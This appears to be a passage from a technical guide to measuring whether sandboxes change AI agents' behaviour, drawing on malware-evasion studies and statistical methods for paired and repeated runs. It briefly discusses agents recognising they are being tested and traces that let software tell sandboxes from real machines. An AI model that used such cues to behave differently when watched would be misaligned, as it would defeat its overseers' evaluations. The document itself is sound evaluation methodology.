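The last step makes sense for malware, but it would ruin many sandbox tests. A sandbox may work by leaving out the login key. The rule would then discard an agent's attempt to delete the key in the unsandboxed run, because the key did not exist in the sandboxed run.

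Disarm then measured how far apart two profiles were with the Jaccard distance. For two sets a and b, this is

J(a, b) = 1 − |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|,

where |a ∩ b| is the number of actions in both sets and |a ∪ b| is the number in at least one. Identical profiles have a distance of 0, and profiles with nothing in common have a distance of 1. In the five-entry example, two successful actions appear in both arms. The other three succeed in one arm and fail in the other, which gives six different elements because the success flag is part of the action. The distance is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

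About a quarter of the malware samples made at least one different lasting change when run again in the same sandbox. A large distance between sandboxes was therefore not enough. For two sandboxes i and j, Lindorfer and colleagues calculated

E = distance(i, j) − max{diameter(i), diameter(j)}.

Here distance(i, j) is the largest distance between a run in one sandbox and a run in the other. The diameter is the largest distance between two runs in the same sandbox. With more than two sandboxes, Disarm used the highest score from any pair. Suppose the largest distance between the on and off arms is 0.60. If repeats within an arm never differ by more than 0.10, the score is 0.50, but if repeats in one arm differ by as much as 0.45, the score falls to 0.15. Disarm flagged a sample if it scored above 0.4. The subtraction is only a simple way to allow for run-to-run noise, and whether a given difference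 exceeds that noise is a statistical question.

Disarm was right on 99.5% of the 185 samples that the researchers had classified by hand. They chose the threshold of 0.4 using those same samples, so the figure probably overstates how well Disarm would do on new ones. Accuracy stayed above 95% at any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6, so it doesn't depend much on the exact value.

They then ran Disarm on 1,686 further samples and flagged 431, or about 26%. If they had counted any single lasting difference as meaningful, they would have flagged 990, or about 59%. Nobody had classified these samples by hand, so the true number is unknown.

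A weakness of the Jaccard distance for access probes is that it shrinks as more entries succeed in both arms. If the developer added 92 such entries, the distance would fall from 0.75 to 0.06, although the sandbox would still block the same three things. An evaluator who has matched the entries one by one should keep the diff and treat a single distance as a rough summary at most.

### BareCloud and hierarchical similarity

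*BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) tackled this dilution by grouping actions in a hierarchy. The levels, from the top, were the type of object (such as a file or a network address), the object's name, the operation and the operation's details. The system calculated the Jaccard similarity at each level, counting only items whose parents matched, and averaged the results.

Suppose two runs make the same 99 file changes, and one of them also contacts a server. The ordinary Jaccard distance is 0.01. In the hierarchy, the runs share one of two object types, so their similarity at the top level is 0.5. Their similarity is 1 at each of the three lower levels, because the network branch is no longer compared there. The average similarity is 0.875, so the distance is 0.125. The method also reduces the effect of random file names, since two runs that create differently named files still match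 at the top level.

BareCloud compared three analysis sandboxes with a bare-metal machine, an ordinary installation of Windows running directly on physical hardware. It ran each sample in all four environments at the same time, so that a remote server was less likely to change between runs. Kirat and colleagues also wrote a "void" program that only waited, to learn what Windows did by itself, and subtracted its profile from the others. A void run would also be easy to add to a sandbox comparison.

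Kirat and colleagues tested BareCloud's method on 111 samples they had confirmed as evasive and 119 they had found not to be. At a threshold of 0.84, every sample it flagged was evasive, but it found only 40.2% of the evasive ones. With the ordinary Jaccard distance, no threshold gave a precision (the share of flagged samples that were evasive) above 88.54%. They ran each sample once per environment and so could not subtract the variation within a sandbox, which means this isn't a full comparison with Disarm.

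With the same threshold, BareCloud flagged 5,835 of 110,005 samples collected over four months from July 2013, or about 5%. The true precision could not be calculated because none of this larger set had been classified by hand. The threshold was set to favour precision over recall, so BareCloud probably missed many evasive samples.

### Comparing only what both arms can show

Kirat and colleagues ran no monitoring software on the bare-metal machine, because malware might have detected it. They could see the network traffic and compare the disk before and after each run, but not which processes the malware had started or stopped. The other three environments recorded system calls, but the researchers reduced all four records to network activity and lasting changes to the disk. If they had kept the process data for those three environments, every sample would have seemed to start processes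 in the sandboxes but not on bare metal.

Disarm applied the same principle to time. One of its monitoring methods slowed programs down much more than the other, so samples got less done under it before the time limit. Disarm therefore usually compared only the first actions in each profile, up to the length of the shorter one. It made exceptions for samples that stopped early or did very little, because their missing actions could be the behaviour change it was looking for.

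A sandbox comparison can easily break this rule, because many sandboxes log the actions they block and the off arm has no such log. If an evaluator counts an AI agent's forbidden attempts from that log, the agent will appear to make them only when the sandbox is on. The evaluator should count attempts from a record that exists in both arms, such as the list of commands the agent issued. The sandbox's log is still useful afterwards for explaining an entry in the diff.

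Restricting the record can make the comparison more accurate as well as fair. When Lindorfer and colleagues included every action instead of only network activity and lasting changes, Disarm's best accuracy fell from 99.5% to 89.2%. An access probe needs a different restriction because reading a login key leaves no lasting change on the disk, so a comparison based on BareCloud's records could miss the most important entry. The probe can record its own reads equally well in both arms, if the evaluator can retrieve its report from both.

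### Finding the reason for a difference

A difference that remains after all this shows that behaviour depends on the environment, but the cause may have little to do with the sandbox's restrictions. Of Disarm's 185 hand-classified samples, 43 behaved differently in at least one sandbox. Of those, 23 were evading one of the monitoring methods, and the other 20 differed because of the Windows installation. Ten of these 20 needed Microsoft's .NET software, which only one of the sandboxes had.

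Disarm doesn't identify causes, but the choice of sandboxes narrowed them down. Two of the four, called Anubis and Admin, had the same Windows installation and different monitoring methods. Admin, User and German had the same monitoring method and different installations. The larger test gave these results:

| Pair of sandboxes | What differed | Samples flagged, of 1,686 |
|---|---|---|
| Anubis and Admin | monitoring | 252 (14.95%) |
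| Admin and German | Windows installation | 58 (3.44%) |
| Admin and User | Windows installation | 121 (7.18%) |
| User and German | Windows installation | 138 (8.19%) |
| Anubis and German | both | 303 (17.97%) |
| Anubis and User | both | 333 (19.75%) |

Changing the monitoring method affected more samples than changing the installation. An evaluator can borrow this design by adding an arm that has the sandbox's software and folders but none of its restrictions. If an AI agent behaves the same way there as in the sandboxed arm, the restrictions probably did not cause the difference from the unsandboxed arm. The agent may instead have lacked a tool it needed or recognised that it was being tested.

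Installed software can still distinguish malware sandboxes from real computers. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) compared seven sandbox platforms with three computers chosen because they had AI software installed. Older checks for virtual machines barely distinguished the two groups, but twelve traces of AI software appeared on the real computers and in none of the sandboxes. The data come from one run per environment in February 2026, and because of how the computers were chosen, the study doesn't show how a typical computer would compare.

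To test the cause, Sui and colleagues installed AI tools and packages on a clean Windows machine over 214 steps, repeating their checks as they went. The share of checks that found a trace rose from 0.6% to 17.8%. The older virtual-machine checks, which the installations should not affect, served as a negative control and stayed between 5.1% and 5.5%. This is good evidence that installing the software produces the traces. However, most of the rise came from Python packages, which accounted for 719 of the 735 traces found at the end. Packages were also the least effective category for telling real computers from sandboxes, because some sandboxes already had Python packages installed.

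## When is a difference larger than run-to-run noise?

An AI agent's score on the same tasks can vary from run to run, even with the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which automated tests check whether an agent has fixed a real problem in a software project. They combined three models with two scaffolds (programs that give a model its tools and instructions) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories, each the full record of an agent's attempt at one task.

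The gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An evaluator who ran one of these agents once with a sandbox and once without could therefore see a difference of several points even if the sandbox had no effect.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove run-to-run noise. The standard deviation (roughly, a run's typical distance from the average) was between 0.7 and 1.5 points at the usual temperatures and between 1.0 and 1.8 points at 0. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), but then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

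A lower temperature can also change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. If people will use an agent at temperature 1, the evaluator should test it at that temperature and deal with the noise in other ways.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged agent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games. The scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, and pairs of evaluations differed by 4.7 points on average. The amount of noise depends on the agent and the tasks, so a noise figure from someone else's benchmark is a poor guide, and evaluators need to measure their own.

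### Same-condition repeats

A same-condition repeat is a pair of runs with the sandbox on in both or off in both, so any difference between their reports is noise.

Suppose an access probe's report has 200 entries, and each entry differs by chance in 1% of pairs of repeated runs. A diff of two runs will then contain an average of 200 × 0.01 = 2 false differences. If the entries vary independently, about 5% of diffs will contain five or more. Two differences between the on and off arms could therefore easily be chance, but fifteen would be very hard to explain that way.

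The evaluator can run a second pair and check whether the same entries differ again. An entry that differs by chance in 1% of pairs will differ by chance in both pairs only once in 10,000 times. Across 200 such entries, an average of 0.02 would differ by chance in both pairs.

This calculation assumes that the noise affects every entry equally, which is often wrong. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time and failed one every time, but its results varied on the other 16. Suppose that 4 of the probe's 200 entries disagree in half of all pairs and the other 196 never do. Each diff still contains two false differences on average, but now an average of one will appear again in the second pair. Five runs in a single arm would expose each unstable entry about 94% of the time, so the evaluator can mark these entries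 and investigate them separately.

Repeated runs should include everything that varies between the arms apart from the sandbox itself. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether further training had changed how two models behave, and found that results for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. If the sandboxed and unsandboxed arms run on different servers, repeats on one server will underestimate the noise. Repeats within an arm also can't reveal a consistent side effect of the sandbox, such as lower scores caused by limits on memory or processor time.

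Kaplan analysed the repeats with the same statistical method as the real comparisons, which is a good check on the method. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice, and Kaplan calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sets of answers. About 2 of the 40 intervals should exclude zero by chance. In fact, 2 did on questions about self-interest, 1 on questions about human oversight, and none on harmful requests. If 12 had excluded zero, the intervals would probably have been too narrow.

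When an AI model grades the agent's behaviour, the grader adds its own noise, which the evaluator can measure by grading the same transcripts more than once. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) does this for agents that use tools. Complete reruns of two agents gave standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points, and repeated grading of fixed transcripts gave 0.95 and 0.8 points. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the comparison is rough, but the grader's share was clearly not negligible. In Kaplan's study, however, the grader accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would have improved precision much more than using a better grader.

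### Pairing the tasks

Agents behave unsafely more often on some tasks than on others, and this variation can hide the effect of a sandbox. Running the same tasks with and without the sandbox removes much of this variation. In this invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks, once with the sandbox and once without, and the evaluator records whether the agent took an unsafe action in each attempt.

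| | Unsafe with sandbox on | Safe with sandbox on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe with sandbox off | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Safe with sandbox off | 4 | 62 | 66 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The agent acted unsafely on 34% of tasks with the sandbox off and 24% with it on. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would calculate the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the 10-point difference, as

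√(0.34 × 0.66/100 + 0.24 × 0.76/100) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 points.

This gives a p-value of about 0.12, which means that if the sandbox made no difference to the rate, a gap of at least 10 points would still occur about 12% of the time. Most researchers would not count that as good evidence of an effect.

The calculation doesn't account for the same tasks tending to be risky in both arms. The covariance measures this tendency, and is positive when high values in one arm go with high values in the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by twice the covariance between the arms' average scores. Here the covariance for a single task is 0.20 − 0.34 × 0.24 ≈ 0.118, so the variance falls by 2 × 0.118/100, from about 0.0041 to 0.0017.

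There is a shortcut. If b is the number of tasks that were unsafe only with the sandbox off, c the number that were unsafe only with it on, and n the total, the paired standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(14 + 4 − 10²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction now runs from about 2 to 18 points. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 240 tasks in each arm to get the same precision.

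McNemar's test gives a p-value for paired results like these. It uses only the 18 tasks on which the arms disagreed. If the sandbox had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of 4 or fewer heads in 18 tosses is about 1.5%. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives an exact p-value of about 0.03.

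The exact version of the test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. At a 5% threshold, the exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For the 14–4 split, mid-p gives about 0.02. The evaluator should choose the version before seeing the results, because the choice can change whether a difference counts as significant. For example, a 7–1 split gives 0.070 on the exact test and 0.039 on mid-p.

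Neither version of the test is much use when sandboxed and unsandboxed runs disagree on very few tasks. If the sandbox appears to prevent unsafe behaviour on five tasks and cause it on none, the exact p-value is 0.0625. With six such tasks, it is 0.031.

Opposite effects can cancel out in McNemar's test too, for example if a sandbox makes the agent safer on 15 tasks and less safe on 15 others. The evaluator might notice this if repeat runs under the same condition disagreed on only 8 tasks, while runs with and without the sandbox disagreed on 30. Disarm used similar reasoning when it subtracted the distances within each malware sandbox.

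Pairing also works only if both arms receive the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment in which the agent in one arm received an altered version of the software project, while the agent in the other received the original. The tasks had the same names, but Jarmak rejected the pairing because the agents would have started from different files.

### Several runs of each task

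Running each task several times shows whether a result was a fluke. In a test of two coding-agent setups, Jarmak found that one led the other by 0.054, mostly because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. After three runs per task in each setup, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task disappeared.

Counting extra runs of the same task as independent evidence can make a difference look more significant than it is. Suppose the evaluator in the 100-task example ran every task five times in each arm, and the agent repeated its behaviour exactly within each arm. If every run were counted separately, the split would become 70 to 20, and McNemar's test would give a p-value below one in a million. But the extra runs would only repeat the first results, so the evaluator would have learned nothing more about how the sandbox affects other tasks.

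To avoid this, the evaluator should count each task as one independent observation. For each task, they calculate the share of unsafe runs in each arm and subtract one from the other. The average of these 100 differences is the estimated effect, and the standard error is calculated from their spread. Jarmak did the same with three runs of five tasks, which left five differences to analyse. The 95% interval, from −0.0005 to 0.0074, narrowly included zero.

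Tasks can also be related to each other, forming what statisticians call a cluster. If an evaluator writes ten tasks by changing the file names in one template, the agent may well do the same thing in all ten. Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a maths test containing the same questions in several languages, and three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and analysed the question, not the wording, as the unit. Access probes can form clusters too, so if one sandbox rule blocks fifty files, the fifty results are evidence only that the one rule works.

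Miller's formula for the variance of a paired difference helps an evaluator choose between more tasks and more runs:

variance = (ω² + σ²off/K + σ²on/K) / n.

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per task in each arm. ω² is the variance of the control's true effect across tasks, and the two σ² terms are the run-to-run variances in each arm. Adding runs per task reduces only the contribution from run-to-run noise, whereas adding tasks also reduces the contribution from variation across tasks.

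In the 100-task example, the three terms add up to 0.17. Suppose that 0.05 of this comes from real differences between tasks and 0.12 from noise. The evaluator could then spend a larger budget in different ways:

| Tasks | Runs per task in each arm | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.7 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |

Writing new tasks takes more work than launching extra runs, so repeating the tasks may still be sensible. Some repeats are also necessary to find out which tasks are unstable.

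If the evaluator cares about only one task, the runs can be the independent units, but the conclusion then covers only that task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation within a pairing, 0.0107, was larger than the whole spread of the six averages, 0.0095. When they compared two pairings on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the worse pairing had the better average in 28 to 44% of possible draws.

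Three runs per arm can be far too few. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about 9 runs per arm are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in a whole-benchmark score, if that score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

The same calculation gives the smallest effect that an existing design could reliably detect. Kaplan calls this the minimum detectable drift and defines it as the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the 100 paired tasks, this is about 11.5 points, so the design was slightly too small to detect a true effect of 10 points at that rate. Doing so would take about 135 tasks, and detecting a 5-point effect would take about 560. These figures assume that the arms disagree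 on a similar share of tasks, which a small pilot can check.

### Testing many entries

If an evaluator tests 200 entries separately and accepts any p-value below 0.05, about ten will pass by chance even if the sandbox has no effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/200 = 0.00025.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The evaluator orders the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used it when they compared how much three agents gained from a larger model. Two of the three comparisons remained convincing, with adjusted p-values of 0.003 and 0.015, and the third p-value rose to 0.71.

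A strict threshold can require many runs, even for a simple script. Suppose an entry is reached in every off run and denied in every on run. After k pairs, the exact p-value from McNemar's test is 2/2ᵏ, so it takes 13 pairs to get below 0.00025. Two pairs seemed nearly sufficient earlier because that calculation relied on the fact that the entry rarely changes by itself, which McNemar's test does not take into account. The evaluator can reasonably rely on this fact for a local file on a restored snapshot, but may need the extra pairs for a connection to a distant server.

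If the list of expected differences includes four entries that the sandbox should block, only those four need a formal test. The threshold becomes 0.05/4 = 0.0125, which takes eight pairs of runs to reach. Other differences in the diff are still worth investigating, but the evaluator should confirm them in new runs before relying on them.

New runs matter because the largest result in a long list is usually partly luck. Kaplan first tested seven kinds of behaviour and chose the two with the clearest shifts. In that test, training on harmful advice reduced well-behaved answers about self-interest by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions, and the reduction was 12 points, so the first figure was probably too high.

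In a behavioural probe, an evaluator who measures deletions, network requests, retries, run length and a dozen other outcomes will probably find that one of them differs between the sandboxed and unsandboxed runs by chance. The evaluator can avoid much of this problem by choosing one main outcome in advance, such as whether the agent deleted a file outside the project folder. Software such as the Python library described in *evalci* (2026) can handle paired results, clusters and corrections for multiple tests.

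### What "no difference" requires

Evaluators sometimes want to show that an agent behaves the same way inside a sandbox as outside it, so that results from the sandbox apply elsewhere. A p-value above 0.05 can't show this. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, it may mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the experiment was too small or noisy to detect one.

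Suppose that in another 100-task test, 9 tasks were unsafe only with the sandbox off and 8 only with it on. The difference is 1 point, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. But the 90% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 8 points, so the sandbox could have raised the unsafe rate by as much as 6 points or reduced it by as much as 8.

An equivalence test can show that any difference between sandboxed and unsandboxed runs is too small to matter. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that any difference is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the negative margin and the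 positive one.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that combining this test with an ordinary one allows four conclusions. With a margin of 5 points either way, they look like this:

| Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 to 17 | There is a difference, and it may be large |
| 3 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter |
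| 1 point | −2 to 4 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 1 point | −6 to 8 | The test was inconclusive |

Moving from the last row to the one above it takes many more tasks. If the arms disagree on 17% of tasks and the sandbox has no effect, the evaluator needs about 580 tasks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 percentage points.

Setting the margin is the hardest part, because it depends on how much harm a change would do. A 5-point rise might be acceptable for clumsy file names but not for deleted databases. When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That is a poor rule for safety work, because an evaluator with a small budget would get a wide margin and could declare a serious change negligible.

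The margin, like the list of expected differences, should be set before the runs. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but acknowledges not formally fixing it before the measurements. Kaplan therefore also reports the smallest range around zero that contains each 90% interval, so readers can apply their own margin.

Tests in the same study can also differ greatly in the smallest change they can detect. With the main model's reasoning on, Kaplan's 30 questions about self-interest, each asked in six wordings, could detect a change of about 3 points. The 35 harmful requests could detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Finding no change is therefore much weaker evidence that behaviour stayed the same on the harmful requests, although they test the more dangerous behaviour.

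### When nothing happens in any run

Many unsafe actions are rare, so an evaluator may see none. If an action never occurs in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 300 runs, that upper bound is about 1%. The rule works because an action with a true rate of 1% has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of never appearing in 300 runs.

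Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed during a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and advises researchers to ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for side effects. An evaluator should also ask how thorough the checks were, since a script that searches only for the command `rm` would miss files deleted through Python.

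The runs must also be independent. Running each of ten tasks 30 times gives 300 runs but covers only ten situations. If the evaluator wants to know what share of other tasks would provoke the behaviour, the sample size is closer to 10 than to 300. If none of the ten tasks provokes it, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on that share is about 26%.

The rule also supports treating the one extra success in Anthropic's computer-use test as chance. No successes in 200 tries is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%, which is higher than the 0.5% rate from one success in 200. The upper bound may be higher than 1.5% because the attacker adapted between tries, so the tries were not fully independent.

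An evaluator can't tell whether the control helps if there are no events in either arm, just as with an access item that fails in both. Detecting a fall in the event rate from 1% to 0.5%, for example, would take roughly 4,700 independent runs in each arm. An evaluator who can't do that many could choose tasks that provoke the behaviour more often, but the result would apply to those tasks and not to ordinary use.

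## What else changes when a sandbox is switched on?

A sandbox usually does more than restrict access. *GlucoAgent* (2026) describes the sandbox around an AI agent that forecasts blood glucose. The sandbox cuts off the network and hides almost all of the machine's files. It also stops any program after 8 seconds, limits it to 512 MiB of memory and 64 open files, clears the environment variables, and supplies one fixed set of Python packages. Running the same program on an ordinary laptop for comparison would change all of these at once.

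Comparing a sandboxed run with an unsandboxed one estimates the combined effect of everything the sandbox changes. That is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to adopt the sandbox as supplied. It isn't enough for an evaluator who wants to say that the access rules changed an agent's behaviour, because the agent may simply have run out of memory. Jarmak similarly warns that if an experiment removes one part of an agent and the prompt or token budget changes too, the result measures "an unspecified bundle of changes".

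The installed software may also change, which is easy to overlook. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), agents try to trigger known bugs from inside a container that has no compiler and no Python. They usually can't build the target program, so they have to submit each attempt to a server to see whether it works. On one of the ten tasks, the project's files happened to include a compiled copy of the target, and agents ran it in 27 of 36 runs. An agent on a developer's laptop could test its attempts locally on every task, and an evaluator might wrongly attribute the resulting difference in behaviour to isolation instead of the installed software.

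*Context Has a Price* (2026) uses two sandboxes with the same isolation, but one adds a read-only Python environment in which the project's tests can run. Any difference in behaviour between them therefore comes from the packages in that environment rather than from the access rules.

### Memory and time limits

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how much resource limits alone can change an agent's score. The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system had guaranteed each container that amount, but killed any container as soon as it used more. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

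Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. These are the main results:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

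Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. This barely raised the score because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4 points, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On a task about fitting a statistical network, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which works even under the tight limit.

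Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, across 227 problems with 10 samples each.

These differences could easily be mistaken for the effect of a sandbox. If the sandboxed runs had strict resource limits and the unsandboxed runs had plenty of memory, success might differ by several points even if the sandbox had no access rules. Choosing a fixed cap that never interferes is also hard. *AgentCgroup* (2026), which measured 144 coding tasks, reports unpredictable bursts of resource use lasting less than a second. A fixed cap therefore tends either to leave most of the memory unused or to kill containers.

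Time limits can matter even more. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs in code. It took finished runs from 21 combinations of model and scaffold and counted only the work completed by various cutoffs. The pass rate was 7.24% at 10 minutes, 26.05% at 30 and 32.30% at 50. Agents told they had only ten minutes might have worked differently, so the pass rate under a real ten-minute limit may be higher than 7.24%. Still, a sandbox that slows every command could make an agent fail many more tasks, even if it blocks nothing.

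Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed resources and the kill limit separately, with enough room between them to absorb brief spikes. The evaluator should choose the gap so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met this criterion (p = 0.40). That p-value doesn't show that the scores were equal, however, and Anthropic reports a spread of just under 2 points across the moderate settings.

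Terminal-Bench used the same method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with generous resources, chose settings that did not affect the final scores, and gave every task a time limit of 8 hours. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, but the maintainers also removed 8 tasks and fixed 19, so the new limits may explain only part of the improvement. The maintainers now require new runs whenever the resources change. An evaluator who changes a sandbox's memory cap should likewise repeat both the sandboxed and unsandboxed runs instead of reusing an old report.

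### Adding a third and a fourth arm

The extra arm borrowed from the malware studies has the sandbox's software but not its access rules. If it also has the sandbox's memory cap and time limit, it can separate the effect of the rules from that of the resource limits. Comparing it with the full sandbox then gives the effect of the rules alone, and comparing it with the off arm gives the combined effect of everything else, including the resource limits.

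A factorial design goes further and tests every combination. In the earlier invented example, an agent acted unsafely on 34% of 100 tasks without the sandbox and 24% with it. Suppose that the sandbox also imposed a memory cap, and that the evaluator ran the two missing combinations:

| | No memory cap | Memory cap |
|---|---|---|
| No access rules | 34% | 28% |
| Access rules | 31% | 24% |

The access rules reduce the unsafe rate by 3 points without the memory cap and 4 points with it, for an average of 3.5. The cap reduces it by 6 points without the rules and 7 with them, for an average of 6.5. The two averages add up to the original 10-point reduction. Most of the apparent safety benefit therefore comes from the cap, perhaps because it kills some runs before the agent reaches the unsafe step.

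The effect of the rules differs by 1 point depending on whether the cap is present. This difference is called an interaction. With the same amount of noise as in the original example, the standard error would be about 2.9 points for each average effect and 5.8 for the interaction. The evaluator would have reasonable evidence that the cap reduced unsafe actions, with a 95% interval for the reduction of about 1 to 12 points. The interval for the access rules would run from a 9-point reduction to a 2-point increase, so the evaluator couldn't yet conclude that the rules had helped. The evaluator could conclude almost nothing about the interaction, because its standard error would be much larger than the 1-point estimate.

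Another approach is to remove one rule at a time from the full sandbox. This works well for finding which rule blocks a particular file, but it can mislead when two restrictions depend on each other. Suppose a task needs a package that the sandbox's image lacks, and the sandbox also blocks downloads. If the evaluator restores either the package or the network, the agent succeeds, so each restriction appears responsible for the whole failure. If the evaluator starts without a sandbox and adds each restriction on its own, neither appears to do any harm. As Jarmak points out, the result of removing a component holds only for the configuration it was removed from.

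Testing every combination of access rules, memory cap, time limit and missing packages would take 2⁴ = 16 arms. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four parts of an agent system with only eight of the sixteen combinations. To do the same for a sandbox, the evaluator would code each restriction as +1 when on and −1 when off, and set missing packages in each arm to the product of the other three. This keeps each restriction's average effect separate from every interaction between two restrictions. Interactions among three restrictions can still distort it, and some of the two-way interactions can't be told apart. With only three parts, it may be practical to test all eight combinations, as *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) does for an agent with three kinds of tool.

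### A three-arm comparison of security policies

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of restriction on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using twelve combinations of model and scaffold. Each task had the same image, memory and processor settings at every level. At the least restricted level, the agent ran as root, the administrator account, with an open network and a writable file system. At the middle level, it ran as an ordinary user. The strictest level also limited the network to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed further privileges.

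Seven of the 89 tasks required something that the strictest policy forbade, such as installing a program in a protected folder. On the other 82, each agent tried every task three times per arm, with these results:

| Arm | Succeeded | Timed out | Gave a wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary user | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Full policy | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

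Success fell by 7.4 points overall, and 5.6 of those points were lost when the agents switched from running as root to running as ordinary users. Someone who had run only the first and last arms might have blamed the network rules for the drop. All twelve agents did worse after losing root. Four of them then did better under the full policy than as ordinary users, so the evidence that the later restrictions reduced success is much weaker.

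The order of the steps affects how much of the loss is attributed to each one. An ordinary user usually can't write to system folders, so making those folders read-only adds little. If the researchers had made them read-only first, that step might have accounted for more of the loss. Davidovich and colleagues don't attribute the last step's effect to any single rule, because several changed together. Even the middle arm had a second change, a firewall rule protecting the cloud provider's control system. That rule probably made little difference, since all 482 refusals they recorded in that arm concerned privileges.

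The time limit contributed to the result even though it was the same in every arm. Under the full policy, agents often looked for another way to get a tool or file, and successful runs took 13% longer than matching runs with root. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts. Another pair of runs with a longer limit would show how many of the agents that timed out would have succeeded.

The scoring program can also undercount successes when the sandbox is on. One task asked the agent to build the database program SQLite. Under the full policy, agents built it in a folder they could write to, but the original scorer didn't check that folder and recorded a success rate of 0%. After Davidovich and colleagues corrected the scorer, the rate was 80.6%, compared with 97.2% for root, so most of the policy's apparent effect on this task had come from the scorer.

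### Why dropping failed runs can bias the comparison

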